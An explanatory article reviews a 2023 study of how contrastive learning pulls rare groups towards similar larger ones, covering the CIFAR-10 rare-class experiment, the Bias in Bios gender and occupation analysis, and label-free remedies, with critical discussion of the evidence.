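# Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning: The Study by Maity, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun

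## The study and the ideas it builds on

*An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning* (2023) is a machine-learning paper by Subha Maity, Mayank Agarwal, Mikhail Yurochkin and Yuekai Sun. It examines what happens to a group with very few examples when neural networks learn from data without human labels. The authors argue that contrastive learning, a popular method for such training, moves the rare group's representations towards those of a similar, larger group. (A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, into which a trained network turns an image or a text.) They also argue that this movement causes part of the errors that classifiers later make on the rare group. They support the claim with an image experiment in which they made one class rare on purpose; a text experiment on biographies from the web, where some occupations and genders are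 already rare; and a mathematical model in which the same movement appears without images or text.

Researchers already knew that rare groups fare badly in supervised training, where the network learns from labelled examples. Remedies existed, such as drawing the rare examples more often or giving them more weight, but many of them require knowing which group each example belongs to. In self-supervised learning, the network trains on a task made from the data itself. This needs no labels, so developers can collect data from the web in bulk, and usually nobody has counted the groups in it. Hong Liu and colleagues had found that classifiers built on self-supervised representations suffered less from imbalanced data than classifiers trained with labels from end to end. Maity and colleagues accept that result but argue that some harm remains, and that part of it is in the representations, so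 correcting only the classifier will not fully remove it.

When the paper came out, Maity, the corresponding author, and Sun worked in the statistics department of the University of Michigan, and Agarwal and Yurochkin worked at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Maity and colleagues presented the work as a poster at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Yurochkin is a statistician with a Michigan doctorate who has published a series of papers on algorithmic fairness since 2020, many of them with Sun. By late 2025, according to a personal web page, Yurochkin led data mixing (deciding how much of each kind of text goes into training) for language models at the Institute of Foundation Models of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on one of the institute's models, lists Yurochkin and Sun as core contributors.

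### How contrastive learning works

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, the network that produces the representations, on a matching task. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced one version, SimCLR, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). SimCLR takes a batch of images and makes two altered copies of each by randomly cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. The two copies of one image form a positive pair, and all the other copies in the batch serve as negatives. A batch of N images yields 2N copies, so each positive pair has 2(N − 1) negatives. The largest batch Chen and colleagues tried, 8,192 images, gives 16,382 negatives per pair. Training adjusts the encoder so that its vectors for a positive pair point in nearly the same direction, while its vectors for the negatives point elsewhere.

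The choice of alterations matters a lot. Two crops from one photograph usually share their colours, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn little about the objects. Chen and colleagues suspected that this shortcut was a serious problem when cropping was used by itself, and they found that combining cropping with colour distortion gave much better representations than using either alone.

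The quantity that training tries to make small is the loss. For one copy it is

loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ) ) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the copy and its partner, and each s₋ is the copy's similarity to one of the negatives. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1. τ is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. The fraction in the brackets is the positive's share of the total, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that share. If the share were 1, the loss would be zero.

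For example, at a temperature of 0.5, a photograph of a car might have a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and similarities of 0.1 and 0.8 to two negatives, a frog and a truck. The exponentials are about 6.05, 1.22 and 4.95, so the positive's share is 6.05 out of 12.22, or 0.49, and the loss is about 0.70. If training lowers the truck's similarity to 0.1 as well, the total drops to 8.49, the share rises to 0.71, and the loss falls to about 0.34. The similarity between the two copies of the car is still 0.9, so the loss roughly halved only because the encoder learned to separate the car from the truck, the negative most similar to it.

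The same formula makes each negative push in proportion to its share of the total, so in the starting position the truck pushes about four times as hard as the frog. A lower temperature exaggerates the difference, and at 0.1 the truck would push more than a thousand times as hard. Chen and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs that Maity and colleagues later used, and 0.5 did best once training had run long enough. They called their loss NT-Xent, but most later papers call it InfoNCE, after an older loss with a slightly different definition, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) explains.

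This procedure uses no labels, so a second photograph of a car counts as a negative for the first, just as the frog does. Because the negatives are whatever else the batch contains, the make-up of the training data directly affects the loss. If trucks are common and cars are rare, training compares each car with many trucks but each truck with very few cars. Maity, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun model the effects of this imbalance mathematically.

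Researchers use labels only after this training, when they usually freeze the encoder and train a simple classifier, called a linear head, on its representations. With this method, Chen and colleagues' SimCLR reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. That was about the same as a standard network trained with labels from the start, but the SimCLR network was four times as wide. At equal width, SimCLR reached 69.3%. Because there are two stages, a mistake about a rare group can originate in the encoder or in the linear head, and Maity and colleagues try to separate these two sources.

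### SimCLR, SimSiam and SimCSE

Maity and colleagues trained their image encoders with SimCLR and, as a second method, with SimSiam, which Chen and He introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020). Like SimCLR, SimSiam compares two altered copies of one image, but it has no negatives. Without negatives, an encoder can match all positive pairs perfectly by giving every image the same vector, which makes the representations worthless. SimSiam avoids this by treating the two copies differently. A small extra network transforms the vector of one copy to match the vector of the other, which is held fixed. The copies then switch roles. Chen and He call holding the vector fixed a stop-gradient, and SimSiam fails without it. A linear head reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet with the stop-gradient and 0.1%, the level of random guessing, without it.

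Chen and He describe SimSiam as "SimCLR without negative pairs". They define contrastive learning as pushing negatives apart, which excludes SimSiam. Maity and colleagues use the term more broadly and include it. The loss in their mathematical model contains negatives, so the model applies to SimCLR but does not obviously cover SimSiam. Yet the two methods gave similar results on images, which suggests that pushing negatives apart does not fully explain why groups merge.

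For text, the authors used SimCSE, which Gao, Yao and Chen presented in *SimCSE* (2021). Sentences are harder to alter than photographs because deleting a single word can change the meaning. SimCSE leaves the sentence unchanged and passes it through the encoder twice with different dropout. Dropout is a standard training technique that randomly switches off some of the network's internal values, a tenth of them by default, so the same sentence produces two slightly different vectors. These vectors form the positive pair, the other sentences in the batch are the negatives, and the loss has the same form as SimCLR's.

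This worked surprisingly well. On a benchmark that compares the encoder's similarities with human ratings, Gao and colleagues scored 82.5 out of 100 with dropout alone and 75.9 when they also deleted one word. The score fell to 43.6 when both passes switched off exactly the same values, which made the two vectors identical.

SimCSE also differs from the image methods in that it fine-tunes a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Maity and colleagues used BERT, so any association between genders and occupations that BERT had learned was in the encoder before the contrastive training began.

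Contrastive encoders are still in use. *PvP* (2025), for instance, applies contrastive representations to training humanoid robots. SimCLR also remains a reference point for theory, and *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) uses it, with a temperature of 0.5, in its experiments.

### Representation harm and allocation harm

The distinction between the two harms in the paper's title comes from a keynote that Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, gave at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2017. An allocative harm occurs "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", Crawford said, as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*. Crawford's example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. A representational harm, as Crawford described it,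 occurs when a system helps to keep some groups beneath others because of who their members are, whether or not anyone loses a resource. One example is Google Photos labelling Black people as gorillas.

A representation harm can lead to an allocation harm. Crawford cited Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The association is degrading in itself, and it may also lose someone a job if an employer runs the search. In a 2018 interview with Microsoft Research, Crawford said that a review of computer-science papers on bias, which she did with Solon Barocas, Hannah Wallach and Aaron Shapiro, found that the field was looking at allocation harms.

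Later authors divide representational harm further. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021) gives a common list: stereotyping, recognition, denigration and underrepresentation. Maity and colleagues treat underrepresentation, meaning too few training examples, as the cause and measure its effects, whereas the list counts it as a harm in its own right.

In Crawford's talk a representation is a portrayal of people. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, gave the idea a geometric form. They treat each person as a point in a space of features and stereotyping as a distortion of where the points lie. In their simplest version one member of a minority group serves as the exemplar c, and every other member p of that group moves towards it:

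p′ = (1 − α)p + αc

At α = 0 the group's members stay in place, and at α = 1 they all coincide with the exemplar, while the majority does not move. Abbasi and colleagues then showed on synthetic data how this distortion affects decisions. When they chose the lowest-scoring member of the disadvantaged group as the exemplar, a regression model's predicted scores for the group fell as α grew. Maity and colleagues look for the same progression from distorted representations to worse decisions in encoders that have learned their representations from data.

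Maity and colleagues also cite Abbasi and colleagues when they call their own finding an instance of stereotyping, because the rare group ends up "lumped together" with a similar majority group and loses its distinctive traits. Abbasi and colleagues' formula instead moves a group's members towards one of their own. Suppose three members of a minority stand at 1, 2 and 3 on a line and the majority stands at 6, an average distance of 4. With α = 0.5 and the member at 3 as exemplar, the distance shrinks to 3.5. With the member at 1 as exemplar, it grows to 4.5. Stereotyping in Abbasi and colleagues' sense can therefore bring two groups closer or drive them apart, whereas Maity and colleagues count only a loss of distance between groups. They take from the earlier paper the general idea that a stereotype can be a distortion in geometry, but not their measure.

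That measure uses cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so a distance of 0 means they point in the same direction. In the image experiment, the authors average this distance over pairs of items from two groups and compare the result with that from an encoder trained on balanced data. They measure allocation harm by classification errors.

Both measures are narrow, and the one for representation harm is much narrower than the usual meaning of the term. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, surveyed existing definitions and found that they included social stereotyping, demeaning language, erasure and the denial of people's self-identification, among others. They considered even this range too limited because most of the definitions cover only observable behaviour. They would add changes in what people believe and feel,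 including about themselves. For example, an applicant whom an algorithm rates as a credit risk may still get the loan but come away with a lower opinion of themselves.

A distance between vectors inside an encoder captures none of this, and nobody sees the vectors. In the image experiment, "harm" refers only to a mechanism, since a car is not harmed by being represented as similar to a truck. Only in the biographies are the groups made up of people. Maity and colleagues suggest a link to harms that the public encounters. Image generators such as DALL·E 2 relied on CLIP, a model of images and text trained with a variant of the contrastive loss, and other researchers had documented social biases in the pictures these systems made. The link is plausible, but the experiments do not test it, because they examine only the encoder and the classifier on top of it.

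## The CIFAR-10 experiment: making one image class rare

The photographs in CIFAR-10 fall into ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The training set holds 5,000 images of each. Maity and colleagues made one class rare by keeping a random 1% of its images (50 photographs), left the other nine unchanged, and trained an encoder on the result. They did this for each class in turn and compared every encoder with one trained on the full, balanced set. The encoder was a ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers. The main results come from SimCLR, with ten repetitions. They repeated the experiment in an appendix with 5% of the rare class instead of 1%.

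The authors removed images at random, so the 50 remaining cars are ordinary cars. In web data, a rare group may differ from the common ones in many ways besides its size, but here it does not. An encoder might still represent cars poorly simply because it saw only 50 of them, and not because it saw more images of the other classes. Training on 50 images of every class would have helped to separate these two explanations, but the authors report no such run.

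### How far the rare class moves

Let D(l, m) be the average cosine distance between the representations of class l and those of class m. The authors measure representation harm by dividing its value under the unbalanced encoder by its value under the balanced one:

RH(l, m) = D(l, m) with l rare / D(l, m) with all classes balanced

A ratio of 1 means the rare class stayed the same distance from the other class, and a ratio below 1 means it moved closer.

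The largest change was between automobiles and trucks, with an RH of 0.78 when automobiles were rare and 0.832 when trucks were rare. Ships and airplanes also moved closer together, with an RH of 0.887 when ships were rare and 0.94 when airplanes were rare. For horses and deer, RH was 0.852 when horses were rare and 0.953 when deer were rare. The variation across repetitions was only about 0.01, so these changes are not due to chance in a single training run.

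The authors' conference slides, *An Investigation of Representation & Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, give the ratios for all pairs among these six classes. Rare automobiles also moved somewhat closer to ships (0.914) and airplanes (0.935), but their distance from deer and horses hardly changed (1.012 and 1.008). The authors explain the three pairs by similarities in both subject and background. Cars and trucks are both road vehicles, ships and airplanes appear against blue water or sky, and deer and horses are mammals that appear against green.

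A ratio of 0.78 means the average distance fell by 22%, which is far short of full merging. For example, two vectors at a cosine distance of 0.8 are about 78 degrees apart, and reducing that distance by 22% leaves them about 68 degrees apart. The change looks more dramatic in the paper's opening figure, a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the representations in which the rare automobiles cluster with the trucks. But t-SNE mostly preserves which points are neighbours and can distort larger distances, so the averages are a better guide to how far the class moved.

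Average distances within the rare class stayed the same or grew, with ratios from 1.00 for trucks to 1.15 for ships. Two classes are easier for a classifier to separate when the gap between them is large compared with the spread inside each. For example, if two cars are on average 0.4 apart under the balanced encoder and a car and a truck are 0.8 apart, the gap is twice the spread. Applying the measured ratios for rare automobiles (1.04 within the class and 0.78 to trucks) gives 0.42 and 0.62, which reduces the gap to one and a half times the spread. The 22% drop in the distance between cars and trucks therefore somewhat understates how much harder the two classes have become to tell apart.

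Maity and colleagues ran SimSiam three times and found the same pattern. RH was 0.834 and 0.882 for automobiles and trucks, 0.878 for airplanes and ships, and 0.827 for deer and horses.

### How much of the error comes from the encoder

Moving closer to trucks is only a problem for cars, in any practical sense, if a classifier then gets them wrong. To find out how much of the error comes from the encoder, the authors used causal mediation analysis, a method for splitting the effect of a cause into the part that passes through some intermediate step and the part that does not. Here the cause is the rarity of a class, the intermediate step is the encoder, and the outcome is the rate of misclassification. They compared three classifiers:

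- a balanced encoder with a linear head trained on balanced data;
- an unbalanced encoder with a linear head trained on balanced data;
- an unbalanced encoder with a linear head trained on unbalanced data.

For cars mistaken for trucks, the quantities are

total effect = P(truck | car; both unbalanced) − P(truck | car; both balanced)

effect through the encoder = P(truck | car; only the encoder unbalanced) − P(truck | car; both balanced)

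and the authors attribute the difference between the two to the head. The total effect was 0.798: making cars rare at both stages caused the classifier to mistake an additional 80% or so of all cars for trucks. Of this, 0.062 came through the encoder and the remaining 0.736 from the head, so the encoder accounts for about 8%.

That share looks small mainly because Maity et al. trained the head on so few cars. They used three quarters of CIFAR-10's test images, which is 750 per class, and for the unbalanced head they again cut the rare class to 1%. This left seven or eight cars among more than 6,700 other images. A head can do very well on such data by almost never predicting "automobile". They then evaluated the head on the last quarter of the test set, where a tenth of the images are cars, and it misclassified most of the cars. The encoder's share would probably have been larger if they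 had cut the rare class less severely at this stage.

The split between encoder and head also depends on the order of subtraction. Maity and colleagues measured the encoder's effect with a balanced head, and did not train the fourth possible classifier, a balanced encoder with an unbalanced head. If that classifier had mistaken an additional 60% of cars for trucks, one could equally attribute 60 points to the head and the other 20 to the encoder. Both splits are legitimate when the two causes interact, as they probably do here. Eight cars may be enough to learn from if the encoder separates cars well from trucks, but far too few if it doesn't.

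The accuracy loss that remains with a balanced head is more useful to a developer. Collecting balanced labels for the head is often feasible because a simple classifier needs relatively few. Retraining the encoder on balanced data, however, requires knowing the groups in a very large unlabelled collection. With a balanced head, accuracy on the rare class still fell by between 7.9 points (trucks) and 15.5 points (deer).

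### Whether merging explains the errors

The paper's argument depends on the errors resulting from the movement towards the similar class, and the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the encoder is worse. The table compares the two measures for the six classes in Maity and colleagues' slides. Both error columns are for an unbalanced encoder with a balanced head.

| Rare class | Similar class | RH | Accuracy lost (points) | Added errors towards the similar class (points) |
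|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | Truck | 0.780 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Truck | Automobile | 0.832 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Horse | Deer | 0.852 | 12.8 | 5.6 |
| Ship | Airplane | 0.887 | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| Airplane | Ship | 0.940 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Deer | Horse | 0.953 | 15.5 | 5.5 |

Automobiles moved furthest and had the most added errors towards their neighbour, which the authors emphasise. But deer lost the most accuracy, although their ratio is the mildest of the six. Across the rows, the fall in distance has a correlation of about −0.5 with the loss of accuracy, the opposite of what one would expect if merging drove the loss. Its correlation with the errors towards the similar class is about +0.5. Six rows are too few to put much weight on either figure, but they don't show a clear link.

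The classes that deer are mistaken for may explain part of this. Only 5.5 of their 15.5 points go to horses and 1.6 to the four vehicles, so the remaining 8.4 must go to birds, cats, dogs and frogs. When automobiles are rare, by contrast, 8.7 of their 9.5 points go to other vehicles. Deer may have moved slightly closer to several animals at once, which a ratio for one pair would not show. RH also doesn't measure how close two classes were at the start. If deer were already near the other animals, a small further move could be enough to make a linear head misclassify them.

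Maity et al. also support the link by noting that the dog class shows the least allocation harm when it is made rare. They suggest that this is because dogs are arguably not connected to any other class. That explanation is hard to accept, since CIFAR-10 also contains cats, which are similar to dogs.

Mediation analysis can't show whether the merging of cars and trucks causes the errors, because it swaps the whole encoder at once. The 6.2 points for cars reflect every difference between the unbalanced and balanced encoders, including the movement towards trucks, the greater spread among cars, and any details of cars the encoder didn't learn from 50 photographs. Maity and colleagues count all of this as the effect of representation harm. Their SimSiam results are a reason for caution, because cars and trucks moved together less than under SimCLR, yet the errors between them that came through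 the encoder were larger, at 14.5 and 6.1 points against SimCLR's 6.2 and 4.5. The experiment establishes that rarity damages the encoder and that this damage lowers accuracy, but it doesn't prove that merging in particular is the cause, though that is plausible.

### The apparent conflict with earlier work

These losses may seem to contradict the earlier finding that self-supervised learning suffers less from imbalance than supervised learning. *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (Liu, HaoChen and colleagues, 2021) compared encoders trained with and without labels on balanced and unbalanced datasets of the same total size. With 116,000 ImageNet training images, MoCo v2, another contrastive method, scored 50.4% after balanced training and 49.5% after unbalanced training, while the supervised network fell from 54.3% to 52.9%. The difference was larger with 29,000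 images, where MoCo v2 lost 0.4 points and the supervised network lost 3.2.

Their explanation is that labels narrow what a network learns. A supervised network learns the features that separate the common classes and may ignore the rest, while a self-supervised one also learns features that happen to be useful for the rare classes. They tested this with composite pictures. In five common classes of 5,000 images each, the left half determined the label and the right half came from a random image. In five rare classes of ten images each, the left half was blank and the right half determined the label. The labels therefore gave a supervised network almost no training signal from the right halves. Linear heads then trained on plenty of balanced data from the rare classes reached 70.1% accuracy on SimCLR's representations and 44.3% on the supervised network's.

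Maity and colleagues accept this result and use their mediation analysis to attribute part of the remaining harm to the encoder. Both results can also hold because Liu and colleagues trained their heads on fully balanced data and reported accuracy averaged over all classes. If automobiles lose 9.5 points and the other nine classes lose nothing, the average falls by less than one point. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, class sizes shrank gradually from 5,000 to 50. SimSiam averaged 81.4% on this data, against 82.0% for a balanced set of the same size, and a gap that small is compatible with a serious loss in the rarest class.

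Later figures partly support this reading. Hoang, Lee and Kang (2025), in *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset*, made the same kind of equal-size comparison on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and reported common and rare classes separately. Accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.4% on the most common classes and from 82.3% to 70.2% on the rarest. However, overall average accuracy also fell by 9.3 points, so SimCLR looks much less robust in their experiment than SimSiam did in the earlier study.

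The CIFAR-10 experiment can't test the comparison with supervised learning, because Maity and colleagues trained no supervised network on their unbalanced data. Going by the earlier study, a supervised network would probably have lost more than 9.5 points on rare automobiles.

### Boosted contrastive learning and later remedies

If the encoder is part of the problem, the obvious fix is to give rare images more weight while training it, but without labels a developer does not know which images are rare. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning with Boosted Memorization*, proposed a way to guess. Networks tend to learn common patterns first, so the loss on rare images stays high for longer. Their method, boosted contrastive learning, keeps a running average of each image's loss from one pass through the data (an epoch) to the next:

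new average = 0.97 × old average + 0.03 × current loss

It then rescales these averages to a score M between 0 and 1, where an image with typical loss gets 0.5. M controls how heavily the method alters the image's two copies, on top of the usual cropping and recolouring. If the mean of the running averages is 2.0 and the furthest any image lies from it is 1.0, an image at 2.6 gets M = 0.8. It therefore receives an extra alteration, such as a shear or a rotation, with probability 0.8 and at up to 0.8 of full strength. An image at 1.7 gets M = 0.35. Heavier alterations leave the two copies with less in common, so the encoder has to learn more about the image to match them.

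The score only estimates rarity, because an unusual picture of a common object can also have a high loss. Zhou and colleagues checked the score against the true labels and found that the running average picked out more rare-class images than the current loss alone, except early in training. Accuracy rose modestly on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. It went from 44.0% to 46.0% on the rarest third of the classes, and the most common third gained nearly as much.

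Maity and colleagues tried the method on their own problem, with three repetitions, and measured both distances and accuracy. RH rose from 0.78 to 0.829 with automobiles rare and from 0.832 to 0.897 with trucks rare. The accuracy lost through the encoder fell from 9.5 to 5.3 points for automobiles and from 7.9 to 3.7 for trucks. The method therefore recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but only about a quarter of the lost distance for automobiles and two fifths for trucks. The two measures improved together, which is mild evidence for the link between them. They concluded that removing representation harm from contrastive learning remained an open problem.

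They also pointed out that the researchers who proposed such label-free methods judged them only by accuracy. One example is Liu and colleagues' method, which treats images in sparsely populated regions of the representation space as probably rare and regularises training more strongly for them. It raised SimSiam's average accuracy on the unbalanced CIFAR-10 from 81.4% to 82.7%.

More recent methods achieve much larger gains. Hoang and colleagues group the training images into clusters, look for clusters whose members lie far apart (a sign of rarity), and add unlabelled images from outside the dataset that resemble those in these clusters. They then train a second encoder on the original images, using the first to guide it. On their unbalanced CIFAR-10, this raised SimCLR's accuracy from 75.3% to 90.3% overall and from 70.2% to 87.4% on the rarest classes. The 87.4% is higher than plain SimCLR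 reached on balanced data of the same size, though the comparison favours their method because it used extra images.

They also measured how well the classes separate, using two standard indices that compare the spread inside classes with the distance between them. On the Davies-Bouldin index, where lower is better, their method scored 2.21 and an earlier method that also used outside images scored 3.38. These indices come closer to measuring merging than accuracy does, but each summarises all ten classes in one number. An index could improve even while cars moved towards trucks, if enough other classes moved apart. Computing RH would have taken little extra work, since the team had labels for evaluation and had already trained SimCLR on a balanced set. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, analyse pruning, another label-free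 remedy, in terms of how strongly a network's neurons learn rare features rather than the distance between two classes.

*Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) audits face images and reports the recent measurement that most resembles merging. It traces each face's representation back to the reference images that influence it most. For Southeast Asian faces, these were often East Asian faces, and the method also found Indian faces conflated with Middle Eastern ones. The audit doesn't show whether a shortage of examples caused the confusion, because it examines which images shape a representation, whereas RH measures how distances change when a group becomes rare.

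## The biographies experiment: gender and occupation in text

For text, Maity and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a dataset in which some groups were already rare. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built it for their 2019 paper of the same name by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They found 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The opening sentence of each biography gives the occupation, and a classifier has to predict it from the rest. Most such biographies are in the third person, so the pronouns indicate the subject's gender, though only as male or female. Women make up about 85% of the paralegals, 38% of the attorneys and 15% of the surgeons.

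Maity and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with SimCSE on most of these biographies, in a single pass, and took their measurements on the rest. With cars and trucks, they had compared distances before and after a group became rare. Here they had only one encoder, so they needed a measure that could be computed from a single encoder.

### The gender ratio

The measure starts from the rarer gender in an occupation, such as women among attorneys. D is again the average cosine distance between two groups:

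gender ratio(l, m) = D(rarer gender in l, same gender in m) / D(rarer gender in l, other gender in l)

If occupation matters more than gender, female attorneys should be closer to male attorneys than to women in any other job, and the ratio should be above 1. The authors treat a ratio below 1 as a warning sign of stereotyping.

Female attorneys are closer to female paralegals than to male attorneys, with the first average distance 0.94 times the second. The same ratio is 0.95 for female surgeons, who are closer to female dentists than to male surgeons, and for female architects, who are closer to female interior designers than to male architects. Male physicians are also closer to male surgeons than to female physicians, with a ratio of 0.96.

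In their conference slides, Maity and colleagues also give the ratio of each group to itself. For female attorneys it is 0.95, so on average they are slightly closer to female paralegals than to one another. This can happen because an average distance depends on how widely the groups scatter as well as on where they lie. If each vector is scaled to length 1, the average of a group's vectors has length 1 when they all point the same way, and it gets shorter as they scatter. The average similarity between two groups is the product of the lengths of their average vectors and the cosine of the angle between those averages.

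Suppose the averages for female and male attorneys both have length 0.6 and lie 20 degrees apart, while the average for female paralegals has length 0.8 and lies 38 degrees from that of female attorneys. The distance from female attorneys to male attorneys is 0.662, and to female paralegals 0.622. The ratio is 0.94, as in the experiment, even though the average for female attorneys points in nearly the same direction as the average for male attorneys. These lengths and angles are invented, but in any data a group can be closer to another group than to itself only if the other group is more tightly clustered. Female paralegals must therefore be more alike than female attorneys, and this lowers the ratio whether or not any groups have merged.

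### Rarity as an explanation

According to the authors, a rare group moves towards a similar, larger one. The group sizes fit this explanation poorly. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) breaks down the training data by occupation and gender, and lists 8,105 female attorneys but only 973 female paralegals. Female architects outnumber female interior designers by two to one. Only the surgeons fit the explanation, with 1,308 women against 3,346 female dentists.

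The lowest ratios also don't belong to the rarest groups. The training data contain 88 female rappers and 136 female DJs. In the slides, which cover ten occupations, female rappers have no ratio below 1 to another occupation, and female DJs have one, at 0.99. Female professors, who number 34,618, have three ratios below 1, all at 0.98. Rappers may have no close neighbour among the other occupations, but in that case the ratios depend mostly on similarity between occupations and very little on rarity.

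Training an encoder on balanced data would help to settle this. It seems feasible for at least some occupations, although Maity and colleagues consider it infeasible because the data are naturally imbalanced. For a different test, De-Arteaga and colleagues built a balanced set of 42,000 biographies, with 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations. Surgeons and dentists both have enough women for such a sample. Computing the ratios on BERT before the SimCSE training would be a simpler check, since BERT may already have placed female attorneys near female paralegals. Maity and colleagues report neither comparison, so the ratios cannot show that rarity or the contrastive step caused the pattern.

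They also give no margins of error for the ratios. The number of pairs behind each average is misleading because the same biography appears in many pairs. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) audited text encoders on the same biographies, each of which appeared in thousands of pairs. A significance test that treated every pair as independent made a difference of 0.0046 in average similarity look overwhelmingly significant. A quarter of the data contains only about 34 female rappers, however many pairs they form. Yadav also found that one large difference between encoders was unstable, and sometimes changed sign, after standard adjustments to the whole embedding space, such as subtracting the average vector. Deviations of 5% or 6% from a single training run call for similar caution.

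### Names and pronouns

Two women's biographies might be close simply because both contain "she" and "her". The top of the gender ratio compares women with women, while the bottom compares women with men, so pronouns alone could lower the ratio. The encoder probably saw these pronouns, since Maity and colleagues do not mention removing them. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) notes that each biography includes the subject's name and pronouns. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (2021), an earlier paper by Petersen, Mukherjee, Sun and Yurochkin, also kept these words in the biographies and swapped them to create versions with the other gender.

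The ratios of groups to themselves suggest the same conclusion. They all lie between 0.92 and 0.96 across the ten occupations in the slides, and they barely differ between female professors (0.96), who make up 45% of their occupation, and female rappers (0.95), who make up 10%. A gender marker present in every biography would produce roughly this pattern.

Removing names and pronouns removes much, but not all, of the gender signal in text. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested nine text encoders on synthetic CVs. A classifier predicted gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy from the original texts and with 74.5% to 80% accuracy after explicitly gendered words were removed. Repeating the biographies experiment on text without these words would show how much of the 0.94 remains.

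### Errors in predicting occupations

To measure allocation harm, Maity and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict occupations from the SimCSE representations. Without a balanced encoder they could not repeat the mediation analysis from the image experiment, so they compared errors by gender:

gender error gap(l, m) = P(predicted m | woman in l) − P(predicted m | man in l)

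When m is the true occupation, this is the difference between how often the classifier correctly recognises women's occupation and men's. They weighted the training examples so that both genders counted equally within each occupation.

The classifier did worst on paralegals. It recognised only 14% of the women and 11% of the men, and labelled 66% of the women and 61% of the men as attorneys. This resembles the confusion of cars with trucks, and it affects both genders because the whole occupation is rare. But as with the cars, much of the error may come from the classifier. Paralegals are about 0.4% of the training data and attorneys 8.3%, so there are roughly twenty attorneys for every paralegal. If some wording is five times as common in paralegals' biographies as in attorneys', a biography with that wording is still four times as likely to be an attorney's, and the classifier will label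 it as one.

Among surgeons, the classifier recognised women and men about equally often, but it tended to mistake the women for dentists and the men for physicians. Suppose it recognises 70 out of 100 surgeons of each gender, then labels most of the remaining women as dentists and most of the remaining men as physicians. A common fairness check that compares only the two recognition rates would find no gap. Yet a hospital searching for physicians would come across many of the misclassified men and few of the misclassified women. This is one of the paper's more useful points, and it holds whatever caused the errors.

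Gender gaps can arise on these data without contrastive learning. Before anyone applied SimCSE to the biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues represented each one by which words it contained, and their classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it correctly identified. Across occupations, the gap in women's favour rose with their share of the occupation, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.74 after the team removed names and pronouns. The rarer gender in an occupation therefore tends to suffer more errors.

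### Reweighting the classifier

Maity and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the classifier's training examples. The first counts every biography equally. The second balances the genders within each occupation without changing the occupation's total weight, so each female surgeon counts almost six times as much as each male one. The third also gives all 28 occupations the same total weight, which raises the paralegals' share from 0.4% to 3.6% and lowers the attorneys' share from 8.3% to 3.6%.

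| Occupation | Problem with equal weights | After balancing gender | After also balancing occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Gender gap | Mostly repaired | Little further change |
| DJ, model | Gender gap | Reduced | Little further change |
| Interior designer | Confused with architects | Still poor | Mostly repaired |
| Paralegal | Confused with attorneys | Still poor | Reduced |

Each scheme corrects the imbalance it targets. The recovery of interior designers suggests that the encoder had kept most of the information that distinguishes them from architects and that the classifier was not using it.

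Maity et al. attribute the errors that remain after weighting to the contrastive stage. That may be partly right, but counting 88 female rappers more heavily gives the classifier no information about other female rappers' biographies, and some paralegals' biographies may read like attorneys'. The remaining errors therefore give only an upper limit on the encoder's contribution.

### Representation measures and decisions

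If merging causes errors, the groups with low ratios should be the ones the classifier gets wrong. Female attorneys have the lowest ratio in the slides, yet the classifier does not confuse them with paralegals noticeably more often than it does male attorneys. Rappers and DJs have some of the largest gender gaps in recognition, even though the women in these occupations have almost no ratios below 1. Female surgeons fit the prediction best, since they are close to female dentists and the classifier mistakes them for dentists.

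Maity and colleagues suggest that the logistic regression uses only the features that help predict occupations, whereas the ratio is computed from all of them. For example, if pronouns bring female attorneys close to female paralegals, a classifier can give little weight to that part of the vector and rely on words about courtrooms and clients. This explanation is plausible, and they could have tested it by computing the ratio only along the directions the classifier uses. If it is right, the gender ratio is a poor guide to which groups a particular classifier will harm.

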